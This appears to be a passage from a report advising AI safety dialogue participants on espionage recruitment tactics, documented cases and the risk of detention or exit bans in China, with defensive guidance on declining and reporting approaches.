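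Even if the paper's contents are worthless to the service, the task shows whether the expert will take money and meet a deadline, and it leaves a record of payments that could embarrass them later. Each request goes only slightly beyond the last, so the expert has no obvious moment to refuse.

James Olson, a former head of counter-intelligence at the CIA, explained this "recruitment cycle" to an American jury in 2021. He testified that all intelligence services use it, according to the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit in *United States v. Xu* (2024), so Chinese participants can expect American recruiters to work in much the same way.

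The person who makes the approach may not be an intelligence officer. In *United States of America v. Kevin Patrick Mallory*, FBI special agent Green (2017) said that "co-optees" help the MSS to find and assess people, and may pose as academics, journalists or business people.

### Elicitation at the dinner table

Suppose a delegate wants to know when an American lab will finish training its next model. If he asks one of the lab's employees directly, she will decline to answer. He might instead say he has heard that the training run failed and wait for her to correct him, since scientists dislike letting an error stand. He might describe a delay at his own company and hope she shares something similar, since most people feel rude if they accept a confidence and offer nothing back. Or he might ask her whether spring or autumn is the better guess.

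Honest scholars do all of these things too, so one leading question is weak evidence of intelligence gathering. It is more worrying if someone asks several delegates about the same unpublished fact, always outside the formal sessions, or takes an interest in a colleague's debts. Participants can avoid having to judge anyone's motives by deciding before the trip which facts they will not discuss and giving everyone the same answer, for example "We haven't published that".

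### Why dialogues are useful, and not only to spies

A dialogue provides some of what a recruiter would otherwise have to find or arrange. Organizers often publish participants' names and biographies, and an annual series gives a new acquaintance good reasons to stay in touch for several years. Hosts commonly pay for flights and dinners. According to Green, Chinese services prefer to meet their sources inside China and will arrange or fund the travel. But most Chinese institutions that invite a foreign speaker also arrange or fund the travel.

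Participants can be valuable to an intelligence service even if they hold no secrets. A retired official may know which proposals the White House would reject, or which of two advisers is losing influence. There may be no law protecting that knowledge, but a foreign government would still want it before a negotiation.

Both governments also have a legitimate interest in what participants learn, and Track II dialogues would be pointless if none of it reached officials. If Chinese scientists discover that American labs fear a particular kind of accident, Beijing ought to hear about it. But a description of a model's weaknesses can help someone plan an attack as well as prevent an accident. Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, defended the government talks by asking whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities,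 "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese host who reads that has reason to be careful.

The following three cases show how intelligence services have used lectures, consulting work and academic travel. None arose from an AI safety dialogue, and it is unclear whether any public espionage case has. The FBI's affidavit against Ashley Tellis mentioned a dinner conversation about AI, but the charges concerned documents at his home.

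### A lecture in Nanjing

In March 2017, David Zheng, an engineer at GE Aviation, received a LinkedIn message inviting him to speak at the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The sender said he ran the university's international exchange office. Zheng specialized in composite jet-engine fan blades, which gave GE a large commercial advantage. He was already planning to visit his family in China, so he accepted. He warned the host that he could not share proprietary information, but he did not tell GE about the invitation, and he copied five of its export-controlled training files to his own computer.

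In Nanjing, the host introduced Zheng to "Qu Hui", supposedly a director of a provincial science association. The man was Xu Yanjun, an MSS officer responsible for acquiring foreign aviation technology. Zheng gave his talk and received an open invitation to return and $3,500, which he understood had come from Xu.

The FBI interviewed Zheng that November. He agreed to cooperate, and prosecutors agreed not to charge him. The FBI directed his contacts with Xu from then on, so nobody can know how far he would have gone without its direction. Xu asked for a list of every file on Zheng's computer, then asked him to bring his work laptop to Europe. He also told Zheng not to send sensitive material from his GE email account and to pick a meeting place where colleagues would not see him.

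Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018, when he arrived with blank memory cards and $7,000 in cash. He was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. Xu said he had wanted only public information. The US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit pointed out that he would not have needed a false name and a cover story to get it, and upheld his 20-year sentence in July 2024. He reportedly returned to China in a prisoner exchange four months later.

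The obvious warning signs in this case came late. Before the lecture, Zheng had seen little more than an unsolicited invitation from a real university that offered to pay his costs, and many honest invitations look the same. The university's close ties to China's defence industry were already a reason for caution, and BIS added the university to the Entity List in 2020. Zheng would have been safer if he had told his employer about the invitation, which he could have done without suspecting anyone.

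Between 2013 and 2018, Xu and his colleagues invited many aviation experts, most of them with connections to China. Before each visit, Xu told local specialists which technology he wanted. These specialists met the guest and then assessed what they had learned. A sensible technical question from a Chinese engineer in the audience could therefore have come from an MSS list.

Legitimate guests of such a host may also attract investigators' attention. According to the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, the FBI found during an unrelated investigation that another GE engineer, Zheng, had lectured at the same university that summer, and suspected that his talk contained proprietary information. A jury later convicted him of conspiring to commit economic espionage. The lecture first drew the FBI's attention to him, though the evidence against him went well beyond it.

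### A client from a Shanghai think tank

Kevin Mallory was a former CIA officer who spoke Mandarin and worked as a consultant. In February 2017 a Chinese recruiter contacted him on social media, interviewed him by phone and introduced him to a client who said he worked for the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. Mallory flew to Shanghai to meet the client in March and again in April.

Mallory said his first work was harmless. He wrote two short papers on US policy from memory and public sources, and received $25,000 in cash over the two trips. The client also encouraged him to look for another government job and gave him a phone for secret messages, which few think tanks give contributors. Mallory had been trained to recognize such methods, and he told the FBI he believed the men were intelligence officers.

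He had already sold them documents. American customs officers had found $16,500 in his bags in April. He then asked a former colleague to arrange a meeting with a government agency, where he reported the contact. In May he showed the phone to FBI agents and said he had passed on only the two papers. To his surprise, the phone displayed some of his earlier messages. In a message the FBI recovered later, he had written, "your object is to gain information, and my object is to be paid for."

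A jury convicted Mallory in 2018, and he received 20 years in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to Prison for Espionage*. The judge set aside two counts because prosecutors had brought them in the wrong district. One of the documents Mallory had prepared to send could have identified people who had secretly helped the United States.

Mallory was sending classified documents within about three months of the first message, which shows how quickly recruitment can progress. But he was not an innocent scholar who was tricked, so his case is weak evidence of how easily a recruiter could fool one.

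Recruiters have since used the same method on a larger scale. In June 2026 *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, a bulletin from the Five Eyes security services (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), warned that Chinese military intelligence officers were posing as staff of consultancies and think tanks and advertising for policy analysts. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* reported thousands of these advertisements. According to Global Times' *Chinese embassy spokesperson strongly condemns UK intelligence agency* (2026), the Chinese embassy in London called the allegation "entirely fabricated" and the Five Eyes the real threat. The denial does not address the court record in cases like Mallory's.

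### The political scientist from Munich

The German case is the closest to a Track II dialogue, because Klaus L. was valuable for whom he knew. He had worked for the Hanns Seidel Foundation, a political foundation close to Bavaria's conservative party. Prosecutors said Chinese intelligence officers approached him in June 2010 during a lecture trip to Shanghai, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *German academic charged with spying for China* (2021). He had been lecturing at Tongji University, an ordinary state university, DW's *Germany charges man with spying for China* (2021) reported.

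Prosecutors alleged that for nine years the head of a German think tank passed on information before or after state visits and international conferences, most of it from senior political contacts. They also charged his wife, who allegedly helped him, according to the South China Morning Post's *German think tank chief's wife also charged with passing secrets to China*. The Chinese intelligence service paid him and arranged his trips to meet its officers, sometimes with a social programme. The authorities intercepted the couple in 2019 as the two were leaving for the airport to meet their handlers in Macau, according to the South China Morning Post's *Think tank chief reported to have spied for Germany*.

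Klaus L. had also been a source for Germany's foreign intelligence service for decades. He told the service about the first Chinese approach but not the later contacts, according to The Business Standard's *Retired German political scientist charged with spying for China*. If so, his early report did not protect him, and it may have made his later silence look worse.

In December 2021 a Munich court gave a former employee of the foundation a two-year suspended sentence for spying for China, according to *Chinesische Spionagetätigkeiten*, a parliamentary question by the Bavarian legislator Schulze (2023). Schulze did not name him, but the details match Klaus L., and the ministry did not dispute them in its reply.

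German law can punish someone for working for a foreign intelligence service even if the information they provide is not secret. A Russian researcher at the University of Augsburg received a one-year suspended sentence for giving public information about a European rocket programme to an employee of the Russian consulate, according to RFE/RL's *Russian Scientist At German University Convicted Of Spying, Handed Suspended Sentence*. He said he had known nothing about the employee's real activities. Participants at a dialogue in Germany therefore cannot assume that private consulting is safe just because they use only published sources.

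### When the host has ties to the MSS

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is the best-known Chinese think tank with intelligence ties. It has about 400 staff, publishes journals, awards degrees and holds Track II and Track 1.5 dialogues. It came under the Ministry of State Security (MSS) in 1983, and outside specialists generally describe it as one of the ministry's bureaus, though accounts differ on its exact position. Geng Huichang, CICIR's president in the early 1990s, later headed the ministry.

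American organizations have worked with CICIR knowing this. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, began a long series of cybersecurity meetings with it in 2009. CICIR writes for China's leaders, so it can pass messages to them, which is much of the purpose of a Track II dialogue. American participants in meetings with CICIR should assume that the MSS will receive an account of everything they say.

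Many CICIR scholars appear to read, write and give briefings, as analysts elsewhere do, rather than recruit sources. A specialist on American politics may have no part in secret operations and may sincerely want an agreement on AI, but probably cannot refuse if the ministry asks for an assessment of a guest. Participants can treat such a scholar as a serious colleague and still keep unpublished facts and personal troubles out of the conversation.

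Checking the host's name offers limited protection. None of the three approaches described above came through CICIR. Two involved ordinary universities, and Mallory's client claimed to belong to a real academy. According to Green, the FBI believed that Shanghai's state security bureau used the academy's employees to spot and assess people, and that the bureau's officers also used the academy's name as cover. Confirming with the academy that someone works there may therefore not reveal whether he is also working for the bureau.

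Funding can be even harder to trace than affiliation. On 30 September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that more than 100 academics with links to Britain had contributed to projects that the MSS funded through the China General Technology Research Institute (Muncaster, 2026, *MI5 Warns Over 100 Academics Helped China's Espionage Plans*). Some of the projects concerned AI, and some of the academics may not have known who was paying. The alert was about research projects and does not show that the MSS funds policy dialogues, but it gives participants a good reason to ask a Chinese host where the money for a follow-up project comes from.

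American intelligence has used the same kind of cover. France expelled five Americans in the mid-1990s after finding a CIA officer posing as a think-tank representative, according to an opinion column in Townhall (2018). Chinese officials who suspect an American institute therefore have a precedent for doing so.

### What the MSS tells Chinese scientists

Since 2023 the MSS has regularly published warnings and case histories on WeChat. One from June 2026 describes a scientist surnamed Zhang who had worked on a classified project in China before going abroad for postdoctoral research. A man who said he managed projects at an investment consultancy took him to dinner, gave him gifts, praised his work and hired him as an adviser for assignments that looked academic. When the man learned that Zhang would be joining a Chinese defence institute, he introduced an associate, according to Global Times'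 *Defense industry employee spared from prosecution after voluntarily reporting foreign spy recruitment* (2026). Zhang realized that he had disclosed details of Chinese research, rejected the approach and reported himself, and the authorities did not prosecute him.

The ministry did not say which country was responsible, and outsiders cannot check the story. The ministry also has a motive to publicize a case in which someone benefited from confessing. But the sequence is plausible because it closely resembles what American prosecutors described in Mallory's case. The CIA has also openly sought Chinese sources, including with recruitment videos in Mandarin that it released in 2025.

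Another warning that month was about foreign services that offered people in China paid research tasks and sent them to technology exhibitions to take photographs and measurements, according to Global Times' *Foreign espionage agencies recruit individuals in China through paid photography, research tasks* (2026). Global Times' *China's MSS exposes foreign espionage cases involving online romance, job offers* (2026) reported that on 26 November the ministry described agents who used online romance, part-time jobs and requests for help.

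None of these cases involved a policy dialogue. A Chinese scientist who has read about them may still hesitate when an American delegate suggests dinner and then offers a fee for a short paper on China's AI labs. Foreign organizers can avoid the resemblance to those cases by sending such offers to the scientist's institution in writing and naming the funder.

### When an American agency calls

American agencies have long asked travellers what they learned abroad. The CIA does this through a domestic branch, usually called the National Resources Division, whose officers interview academics and business people who agree to talk. A Senate committee reported in 1976 that the CIA was also using several hundred American academics for other purposes, including finding potential recruits and making introductions. It is unclear how often the agency now contacts people who attend AI dialogues.

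Most private citizens can decline such an interview, but people with a security clearance must still meet their reporting duties. Anyone who talks to a federal agent must tell the truth. The charges against Mallory included making false statements as well as espionage.

Agreeing to help the CIA is much riskier before a meeting than after it. An American who leaves for Beijing with a list of the agency's questions is collecting intelligence for it, rather than recounting what they heard as a participant, and risks a long prison sentence in China. The other delegates would be in danger too, because the MSS would have good reason to investigate everyone at the meeting. Participants should refuse any such list, however harmless the questions seem.

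An interview after the trip also carries risk. If the participant agreed to it in advance, or plans to return to China, Chinese investigators could treat the two trips as one assignment.

### How to answer an approach

An approach often looks like ordinary academic hospitality for some time. The table shows where the two begin to differ.

| Subject | Ordinary practice | Reason to stop and report |
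|---|---|---|
| Payment | The host institution pays costs and gives a receipt | Someone outside the institution hands over cash |
| Writing | A signed paper for publication | A private paper for a client who stays in the background |
| Messages | Email to a work address | A request to avoid work email, or the gift of a phone |
| Questions | Published research and policy views | File lists, work laptops or an official's private opinions |
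| Next meeting | The next round of the dialogue | A meeting alone in a third country, at the host's expense |

A participant who sees something in the last column should politely decline and end the conversation. They don't need to accuse anyone, and doing so is unwise in the recruiter's own country. Saying that their employer does not allow outside work is enough. They should accept no money and sign nothing, then write down the names, dates and requests once they are somewhere safe. Americans can report the approach to their employer's security office and the FBI, and can wait until they are home unless they feel in danger. Participants should also be careful with attached files and links, because some approaches are attempts to break into a device.

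Chinese participants have less choice about reporting an approach, since Chinese law requires them to report espionage. If an American officer approaches them in San Francisco, they can refuse and leave. If FBI agents press them for information, they can ask for a lawyer before answering. Reporting the approach at home may lead to awkward questions about the rest of the trip, but the authorities are likely to treat them much more harshly if they discover the contact themselves.

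Playing along to find out what the recruiter wants is a mistake. Mallory told the FBI that he had only been stringing his client along. He was lying, but an honest amateur who played along would leave much the same trail of messages and payments. Reporting only part of the contact is also dangerous, as it was for Klaus L. and Mallory.

### Does briefing one's own government compromise a dialogue?

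Reporting to governments can make participants less candid. A Chinese professor who imagines their remarks in an American intelligence file will say less, and some participants feel that any report betrays the group's trust. But if neither delegation reported anything, the dialogue would not inform either government. Chinese delegates from state institutions often have to report on foreign trips, so a rule of silence would in practice bind mainly the Americans.

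When participants brief their own governments on a dialogue, hiding the briefing does more harm than giving it. At the first session, organizers can tell everyone that each side will describe the discussion to its government without saying who said what. They can also agree on a written summary for both governments. American participants would do better to brief State Department diplomats than the CIA, because diplomats are the intended audience and a meeting with them is easier to explain in Beijing.

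Even with these arrangements, neither delegation controls where a report goes next. A diplomat can pass a memo to an intelligence agency, and a remark may identify its unnamed speaker if only one person in the room could have known the fact. If the memo leaked, the American who wrote it would probably suffer nothing, but the Chinese speaker could be investigated for supplying intelligence. Participants should therefore leave such remarks out of the report, however interesting they are.

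## How likely is a visitor to be detained or stopped from leaving China?

Chinese authorities detain very few American visitors on security grounds. For a researcher or policy specialist on a short professional trip, a reasonable guess at the risk is about 1 in 10,000, though the true figure could be several times higher or lower. The risk is much smaller for a tourist and larger for a former US official who was born in China and studies a sensitive subject. Even a small risk deserves attention, because someone suspected of espionage can spend more than a year in custody before seeing a lawyer.

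### Who can stop a foreigner from leaving

Chinese authorities can impose an exit ban without arresting or charging anyone. Article 28 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, gives four grounds for stopping a foreigner from leaving. The first covers suspects and defendants in criminal cases and people who have not finished a sentence. Courts can also stop someone involved in an unsettled civil case, and central or provincial government departments can stop an employer who owes wages. The fourth ground is open-ended and covers any other situation that Chinese laws or regulations provide for.

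The Counter-Espionage Law also lets state security bodies at provincial level or above tell the immigration authorities to stop a suspected spy from leaving China, without a court order. Anti-corruption investigators can ban people connected with a case from leaving, even if they are not suspects. A delegate could therefore face an exit ban because investigators want information about a Chinese colleague.

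According to the State Department's *Travel advisory* (2026), Chinese authorities have used exit bans to make people take part in investigations, to settle civil disputes in favour of Chinese citizens, to bring relatives back from abroad and to gain leverage over foreign governments. In some cases, officials told Americans they could leave only if they gave certain testimony, even when the Americans said it would be false.

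In a civil case, travellers can usually end a ban by settling the claim or giving the court a financial guarantee. A ban from a security agency is much harder to contest, and the State Department warns that there may be no way to challenge it in court. People under an exit ban can usually live in a hotel, call home and hire a lawyer. But they don't know when they can leave, and some bans in business disputes have lasted for years.

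### What happens after an arrest

In espionage cases, MSS officers have the same powers as the police. They can hold a suspect for up to 37 days before prosecutors must decide whether to approve a formal arrest. The investigation and the prosecutors' review can then take more than a year, and bail is rare.

Investigators can also place people suspected of crimes against state security under residential surveillance at a designated location. They can hold the suspect, usually alone, for up to six months in a place they choose, often a guesthouse or a building they run themselves, rather than the suspect's home. This requires approval from a more senior police or security office, but not from a judge. Officers normally have to inform the family within 24 hours, but they don't have to say where the person is. The ordinary time limits start only when this period ends.

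In most Chinese criminal cases, a detention centre must arrange for a lawyer to meet the detainee within 48 hours of the lawyer's request. In state-security cases, the lawyer needs permission from the investigators, who can withhold it for as long as the investigation lasts.

Consular officers can usually visit sooner. Under the 1980 consular convention between the United States and China, the authorities must notify the other country's consulate within four days of detaining one of its citizens. They must allow a visit within two days of giving notice, and further visits at least once a month if the consulate asks. The general treaty on consular relations requires notice only if the detainee wants it, but the US–China convention requires it in every case. American police who detain a Chinese delegate must therefore inform the Chinese consulate, even if the delegate doesn't want them to.

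The State Department says that Chinese notices under the convention do not always arrive on time. If an American enters China on a Chinese travel document instead of a US passport, the Chinese authorities do not have to notify anyone. Moving a meeting to Macau would slow consular help, because American diplomats need a visa to go there and may wait a week or longer for it.

### Min Zin

Of the recent detainees, Min Zin most resembles a participant in a Track II dialogue. He is an American citizen born in Myanmar who runs ISP-Myanmar, a think tank that studies the country from abroad. *US scholar with history of activism in Myanmar arrested in China* (Wu, 2026) reports that ISP-Myanmar held regular exchanges with Chinese think tanks. The organisation's *Statement on the Wrongful Detention of U Min Zin* (2026) says he flew to Kunming, in the south-western province of Yunnan, on 3 June 2026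 "for the sole purpose of attending an academic workshop".

Chinese officers detained him inside the airport. He had been on the phone to colleagues and family about his arrival when contact broke off, and they did not know where he was for 48 hours, a senior State Department official told Reuters (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). The official said the detained man had a valid visa and had used it for earlier academic conferences in China. The authorities in Yunnan eventually told American diplomats that he was under criminal investigation.

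Accounts differ on who invited him. The State Department official said the Chinese government did, while diplomats and others who spoke to NPR for *China arrests a U.S. scholar with a history of Myanmar activism* said a Chinese academic institution did. Both may be right, since the state runs most such institutions.

The Chinese government has said little about the evidence. On 12 June a foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said the authorities suspected Min Zin of "espionage and endangering Chinese national security". ISP-Myanmar rejects the allegations and says it works from open sources.

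Joshua Kurlantzick, a scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the real reason was Min Zin's activism and his institute's research on China. *China's Transnational Repression Is Being Met With a Deafening Silence* (Kurlantzick, 2026) points out that the institute had published detailed analyses of Chinese infrastructure projects in Myanmar and of Beijing's support for the country's military rulers. The institute had also written about Myanmar's rare earth exports to China. This explanation is plausible, particularly because Myanmar's president was due in China on a state visit the following week, but nobody outside the investigation can test it.

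Kurlantzick goes too far in writing that cases like this "are now the norm, even for U.S. citizens". NPR described national security charges against Americans in China as rare, with only a few known cases in recent years. Kurlantzick's main figure, 319 incidents since 2014, comes from a count of physical repression that governments carry out beyond their own borders, so it does not measure the danger to visitors in China.

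In August, the United States designated the American scholar Min Zin as wrongfully detained. By late September, Chinese authorities had held him for more than 100 days at what human rights groups call a "black site", according to CBS News' *Wife of American scholar wrongfully detained in China* (2026).

### Youlin Chen

Youlin Chen is a seismologist who was born in China, lives in Boston and became an American citizen in 2011. In October 2024 he went to Beijing to see his parents. He also lectured on his work at two universities, according to AsiaOne's *China detains US seismologist who has studied North Korean nuclear tests* (2026). State security officers arrested him at the airport on 5 November as he was about to fly home. He faces an espionage charge, which his family denies.

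Chen works out whether an underground shock was an earthquake or a nuclear explosion, and he has studied North Korea's nuclear tests. He worked for an American government contractor on research funded by the State Department and an Air Force laboratory. An adviser to the family, Eric Lebson, said that Chen never had a security clearance, used publicly available Chinese data and collaborated with Chinese academics. Reuters examined one of his papers, from 2020, which was marked on its cover as approved for public release.

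He went 434 days without access to his lawyer, according to Senator Markey's office (2026). His wife, Yufang Rong, said officials had questioned him more than 100 times about his work on the North Korean tests. American diplomats have visited him several times, but Chinese officials are always present and the diplomats may not discuss his case with him, according to *Dr. Youlin Chen*, a profile by the Foley Foundation, an American group that campaigns for hostages and detainees. He has diabetes and high blood pressure. He has not been able to speak to his family since his arrest.

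Lebson believes that China wants Chen's expertise to hide its own underground tests. This is an advocate's inference, but the questions Rong described are consistent with it. If Lebson is right, publishing the research did nothing to protect Chen, because the interrogators wanted his skill rather than any secret he had taken. A specialist in testing AI models for dangerous abilities might be valuable in the same way.

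China's foreign ministry denied any "wrongful detention" but did not deny that Chen was in custody, according to CBS News' *China rejects report that U.S. scientist Youlin Chen is being wrongfully detained* (2026).

The State Department took 16 months to designate Chen as wrongfully detained, compared with about 11 weeks for Min Zin. It decided in March 2026 but kept the decision quiet to leave room for diplomacy. Rong said officials had told her that Trump raised the case with Xi in May and that Xi promised to look into it. *Family says US seismologist has been detained in China* (Tang, 2026) reported that the family went public in July because nothing had happened.

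Trump told Reuters in an interview that an aide had raised both men's cases in November during the visit to Shenzhen (*Trump says aide raised with Chinese side detention of two Americans*, AsiaOne, 2026). Both were still in custody then, and by early December there was no sign that China had released either. China does not recognize the American designations.

The House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar Statement on the Wrongful Detention of American Dr. Youlin Chen* (2026) cites Chen's case in support of John Moolenaar's bill to restrict research with listed Chinese organizations. The case is good evidence that scientists can be in danger in China, but weaker evidence for the bill, since a limit on federal research funds would not have stopped Chen from visiting his parents.

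### Michael Kovrig and the Hokkaido professor

Two older cases involving other nationalities have known outcomes. Michael Kovrig, a Canadian, analysed north-east Asia for the International Crisis Group, a non-profit that works to prevent wars. He was on leave from Canada's foreign ministry and had earlier served as a diplomat in Beijing. Chinese officers detained him there in December 2018, nine days after Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive, at the request of the United States.

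Kovrig spent nearly six months in solitary confinement under residential surveillance, and he later said officers questioned him for six to nine hours a day. The foreign ministry at first suggested that the Crisis Group had broken Chinese law by not registering as a foreign NGO. Prosecutors then charged Kovrig with spying. A court tried him in private in March 2021 and refused to admit Canadian diplomats. He flew home that September, after 1,019 days, within hours of Meng's release. Beijing said he was on bail for medical reasons and denied any exchange, but the timing makes the denial hard to believe.

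Chinese officers arrested another Canadian, the businessman Michael Spavor, on the same day as Kovrig. Spavor later blamed his arrest on Kovrig, saying Kovrig had passed information from their conversations to the Canadian government without telling him. Kovrig has denied spying. A Track II participant who writes reports for their own government could face the same accusation from a colleague as well as from the MSS.

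In September 2019 the MSS detained Nobu Iwatani, a Hokkaido University professor of modern Chinese history who had previously worked at a research institute of Japan's defence ministry. He was in Beijing at the invitation of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state body. The Chinese foreign ministry said that officers had found material involving state secrets in his hotel room, and that he had admitted collecting secret material in the past and expressed repentance. The authorities released him on bail in November, after about two months. Japanese press reports suggested that the material included old books about the Sino-Japanese war. The case that sent Xu Zerong to prison also involved historical books.

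Iwatani's admission in custody is poor evidence of what he did, because he had a strong reason to say whatever would get him home. His early release does show that a detention can end within weeks if the authorities want it to, though the detainee has little control over that.

### Two exit bans in 2025

In July 2025 the State Department confirmed that China was preventing an employee of the US Patent and Trademark Office, part of the Commerce Department, from going home. The employee had travelled privately. A week earlier, news had emerged that Chenyue Mao, a US-based banker at Wells Fargo, could not leave China (Newsday, 2025). The bank suspended all travel to the country.

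A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that Mao was "involved in a criminal case" and called it an individual judicial matter. He gave no details about the government employee, saying only that China handles entry and exit according to law. Neither government's statements make clear how the two cases ended.

Neither traveller was attending a dialogue, so their cases are better evidence of who can run into trouble than of the risks of attending meetings. The patent office employee's case suggests that a former official is no safer on a family visit than on a professional trip. Relatives of people under investigation can also be stopped from leaving. Two American siblings who went to see family in China could not leave for three years, until 2021.

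### What the State Department warns

The State Department issued a new travel advisory on 4 September 2026. It told Americans to exercise increased caution in mainland China, which is the second of four levels, and named the people whom Chinese authorities may target:

- Americans of Chinese heritage or origin
- people involved in business disputes, or with ties to American companies that are
- current and former members of US law enforcement, the military or intelligence agencies
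- travellers on programmes that the US government funds
- anyone else with present or past connections to the US government

A typical American delegation to a Track II dialogue could include someone from each group except perhaps the second. Accepting a State Department grant may also put every traveller in the fourth group, which is a reason to fund meetings in China privately.

The department advises travellers not to express views, even privately, that might seem negative about China. Delegates cannot follow this advice and still explain why the US government distrusts Chinese promises about military AI, which may be their main reason for attending. In practice, a delegate can criticize a policy in a formal session that the host has arranged and avoid jokes about Chinese leaders on WeChat.

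The State Department added a "D" indicator for wrongful detention to its *Travel advisory* (2026) on October 19. Talcott (2026) had reported the plan three days earlier in *State Department warns travelers to China they risk “wrongful detention”*. In September, senators from both parties had proposed a resolution calling for the change, citing Chen and Min Zin. The advisory level stayed at two. A spokesperson said that an indicator describes a specific danger while the level reflects a broader assessment of security, according to 彭 (2026) in *美擬調高中國旅行警告「非法拘押」風險 新增D類標識*.

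No arrest after Min Zin's prompted the new indicator, so a trip in late October was probably no more dangerous than one in early September. The advisory level is also a poor measure of changes in risk. Washington lowered it from three to two in November 2024, after China released three Americans it had held for years, but state security officers arrested Chen that same month.

### How many Americans does China hold?

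Published counts range from two people to more than 200, largely because they cover different things. The Jerusalem Post noted that rights groups' estimates run from a dozen to hundreds. China says there are no wrongful detentions.

| Source | Number | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government, November 2026 | 2 | Americans designated as wrongfully detained | Cases under review or without enough evidence |
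| Foley Foundation, July 2026 | At least 12 | Americans it considers unjustly held, including under exit bans | Cases it does not know about |
| Dui Hua | More than 200 in custody, about 30 under exit bans | Americans held for any alleged offence | A judgement about which cases are unjust |
| Carr and Wroldsen | 29 Americans among 128 foreigners, 1995–2019 | Exit bans found in public sources | Bans that nobody reported |

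The Dui Hua estimate is several years old. It includes people accused of ordinary crimes such as drug smuggling, and Americans who live in China as well as visitors. It is therefore too high as a count of security detentions, and people who quote it as the number of American hostages misuse it.

Chris Carr and Jack Wroldsen, two business law scholars, published a study of exit bans in 2022 that focused mainly on the risks of doing business in China. They found 29 Americans who had been banned from leaving over 25 years, or roughly one known case a year. The true number must be higher, since companies and families often keep quiet while they negotiate. Many of the bans they found arose from commercial disputes, which a scientist with no business in China avoids.

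### Working out the risk of one trip

The simplest estimate divides known cases by visits. Between November 2024 and November 2026, four cases of people travelling from abroad became public, or two a year: Chen, Mao, Min Zin and the patent office employee. Chinese statistics recorded more than two million American visits a year before the pandemic, and travel has only partly recovered, so one million a year is a reasonable assumption now. That gives one case per 500,000 visits, or one per 50,000 if nine out of ten cases never become public.

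The Dui Hua count gives a rough upper limit. Suppose 230 Americans are detained in China or barred from leaving at any one time, and each case lasts three years on average. Then about 77 new cases begin each year, or one for every 13,000 visits. But many of those people are suspected of ordinary crimes, and some are residents. China's 2020 census found about 55,000 Americans living on the mainland.

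Both figures include tourists, who make up much of the total and rarely interest the MSS. A dialogue participant needs to know the risk for researchers and policy specialists on professional trips. For that group, the numerator is two cases in two years, Chen and Min Zin. Chen travelled mainly to see his family, but he is included because he gave lectures and his interrogators asked about his research.

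Nobody publishes the denominator. The table shows how much the answer depends on it.

| Assumption | Cases a year | Professional trips a year | Risk per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Middle | 1 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| High | 3 | 2,000 | About 1 in 700 |

The high row assumes that two cases stay secret for each one that becomes public, and it counts only trips by people who work on security, foreign policy or strategic technology. Some dialogue participants fit that description fairly well, so the high row isn't just a worst case.

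Even with an exact count of trips, the detention rate would be uncertain. Two cases in two years could come from a long-run average as low as one every eight years or as high as three or four a year. Starting the count in the month of Chen's arrest also pushes the rate up, because it guarantees at least one case. But the rate may understate the risk to the people with most to fear, because they may already have stopped travelling.

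These figures also leave out other nationalities. Japan's government has counted at least 17 of its citizens detained on suspicion of espionage since China's first Counter-Espionage Law took effect in 2014. Most were not academics, but the number shows that China detains foreigners for alleged spying more often than the American cases alone suggest.

An organizer's chance of having a participant detained grows with the number of trips. Taking ten Americans to China every year for ten years involves 100 individual trips. The chance that China detains at least one participant over that period is about 1% on the middle assumption and about 14% on the high assumption.

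#### Questioning is much more common

Most trouble with the security services falls well short of prison. Sheena Greitens and Rory Truex surveyed more than 500 China scholars in 2018 and published the results in *The China Quarterly* in 2020. About 9% said that police or security officers had interviewed them informally, or "taken them for tea", in the previous ten years. About 5% reported some difficulty getting a visa. Greitens and Truex called such experiences "a rare but real phenomenon".

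If the average respondent visited China once a year, 9% interviewed over ten years is roughly one interview per 100 trips, about 100 times the middle estimate for detention. The comparison is rough because some scholars had several interviews and others travelled more often. Scholars who do fieldwork in villages or archives also have more chances to upset a local official than a delegate who spends three days in a hotel. But the survey predates Kovrig's arrest and most of the recent security laws, and it could not have reached anyone then in a Chinese prison.

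If anything happens to a delegate, it will therefore probably be a polite conversation with an official who wants to know about the meeting. The authorities can also expel a foreigner, and anyone they deport under the Counter-Espionage Law cannot return for ten years.

### What changes the risk

A visitor's ancestry probably affects the risk a great deal. Chen was born in China, as Mao reportedly was, and the State Department says that Chinese authorities have disproportionately investigated Americans of Chinese descent for espionage, especially those who have worked for the US government. Former Chinese citizens who have not formally given up their Chinese nationality can face an exit ban until they complete the paperwork, so they need to do this before they travel. Americans of Chinese descent also visit China more often than other Americans, which explains part of their share of the cases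 but does not reduce the risk of any single trip.

Most of the people in these cases had government ties. The State Department and Air Force had funded Chen's research, the patent office employee worked for the government, Kovrig was a diplomat on leave and Iwatani had worked for a defence institute. If people with such ties made a fifth of professional trips but accounted for two-thirds of the detentions, their risk per trip would be a little over three times the average and eight times everyone else's. These shares are guesses, but they illustrate how an average could understate the risk to a retired intelligence official.

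The subject of someone's research can matter even if all of it is public. Chen studied nuclear tests, and Min Zin studied China's interests in a neighbouring war. No public case appears to involve a foreign AI safety researcher. That is mildly reassuring, but few such researchers visit China each year, so the absence of cases could easily be luck. A specialist in how models fail is probably safer than one who maps the supply of chips to Chinese data centres, because the mapping is closer to what Chinese investigators treat as intelligence.

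Timing can outweigh all of these. China arrested Kovrig nine days after Canada arrested someone whom Beijing wanted back, though his work had not become more sensitive in that time. If the United States or one of its allies detains a prominent Chinese executive or scientist, delegates should consider postponing a trip, even one that would have been reasonable a week earlier. Good relations offer limited reassurance, since China arrested Min Zin only weeks after Trump's friendly visit to Beijing.

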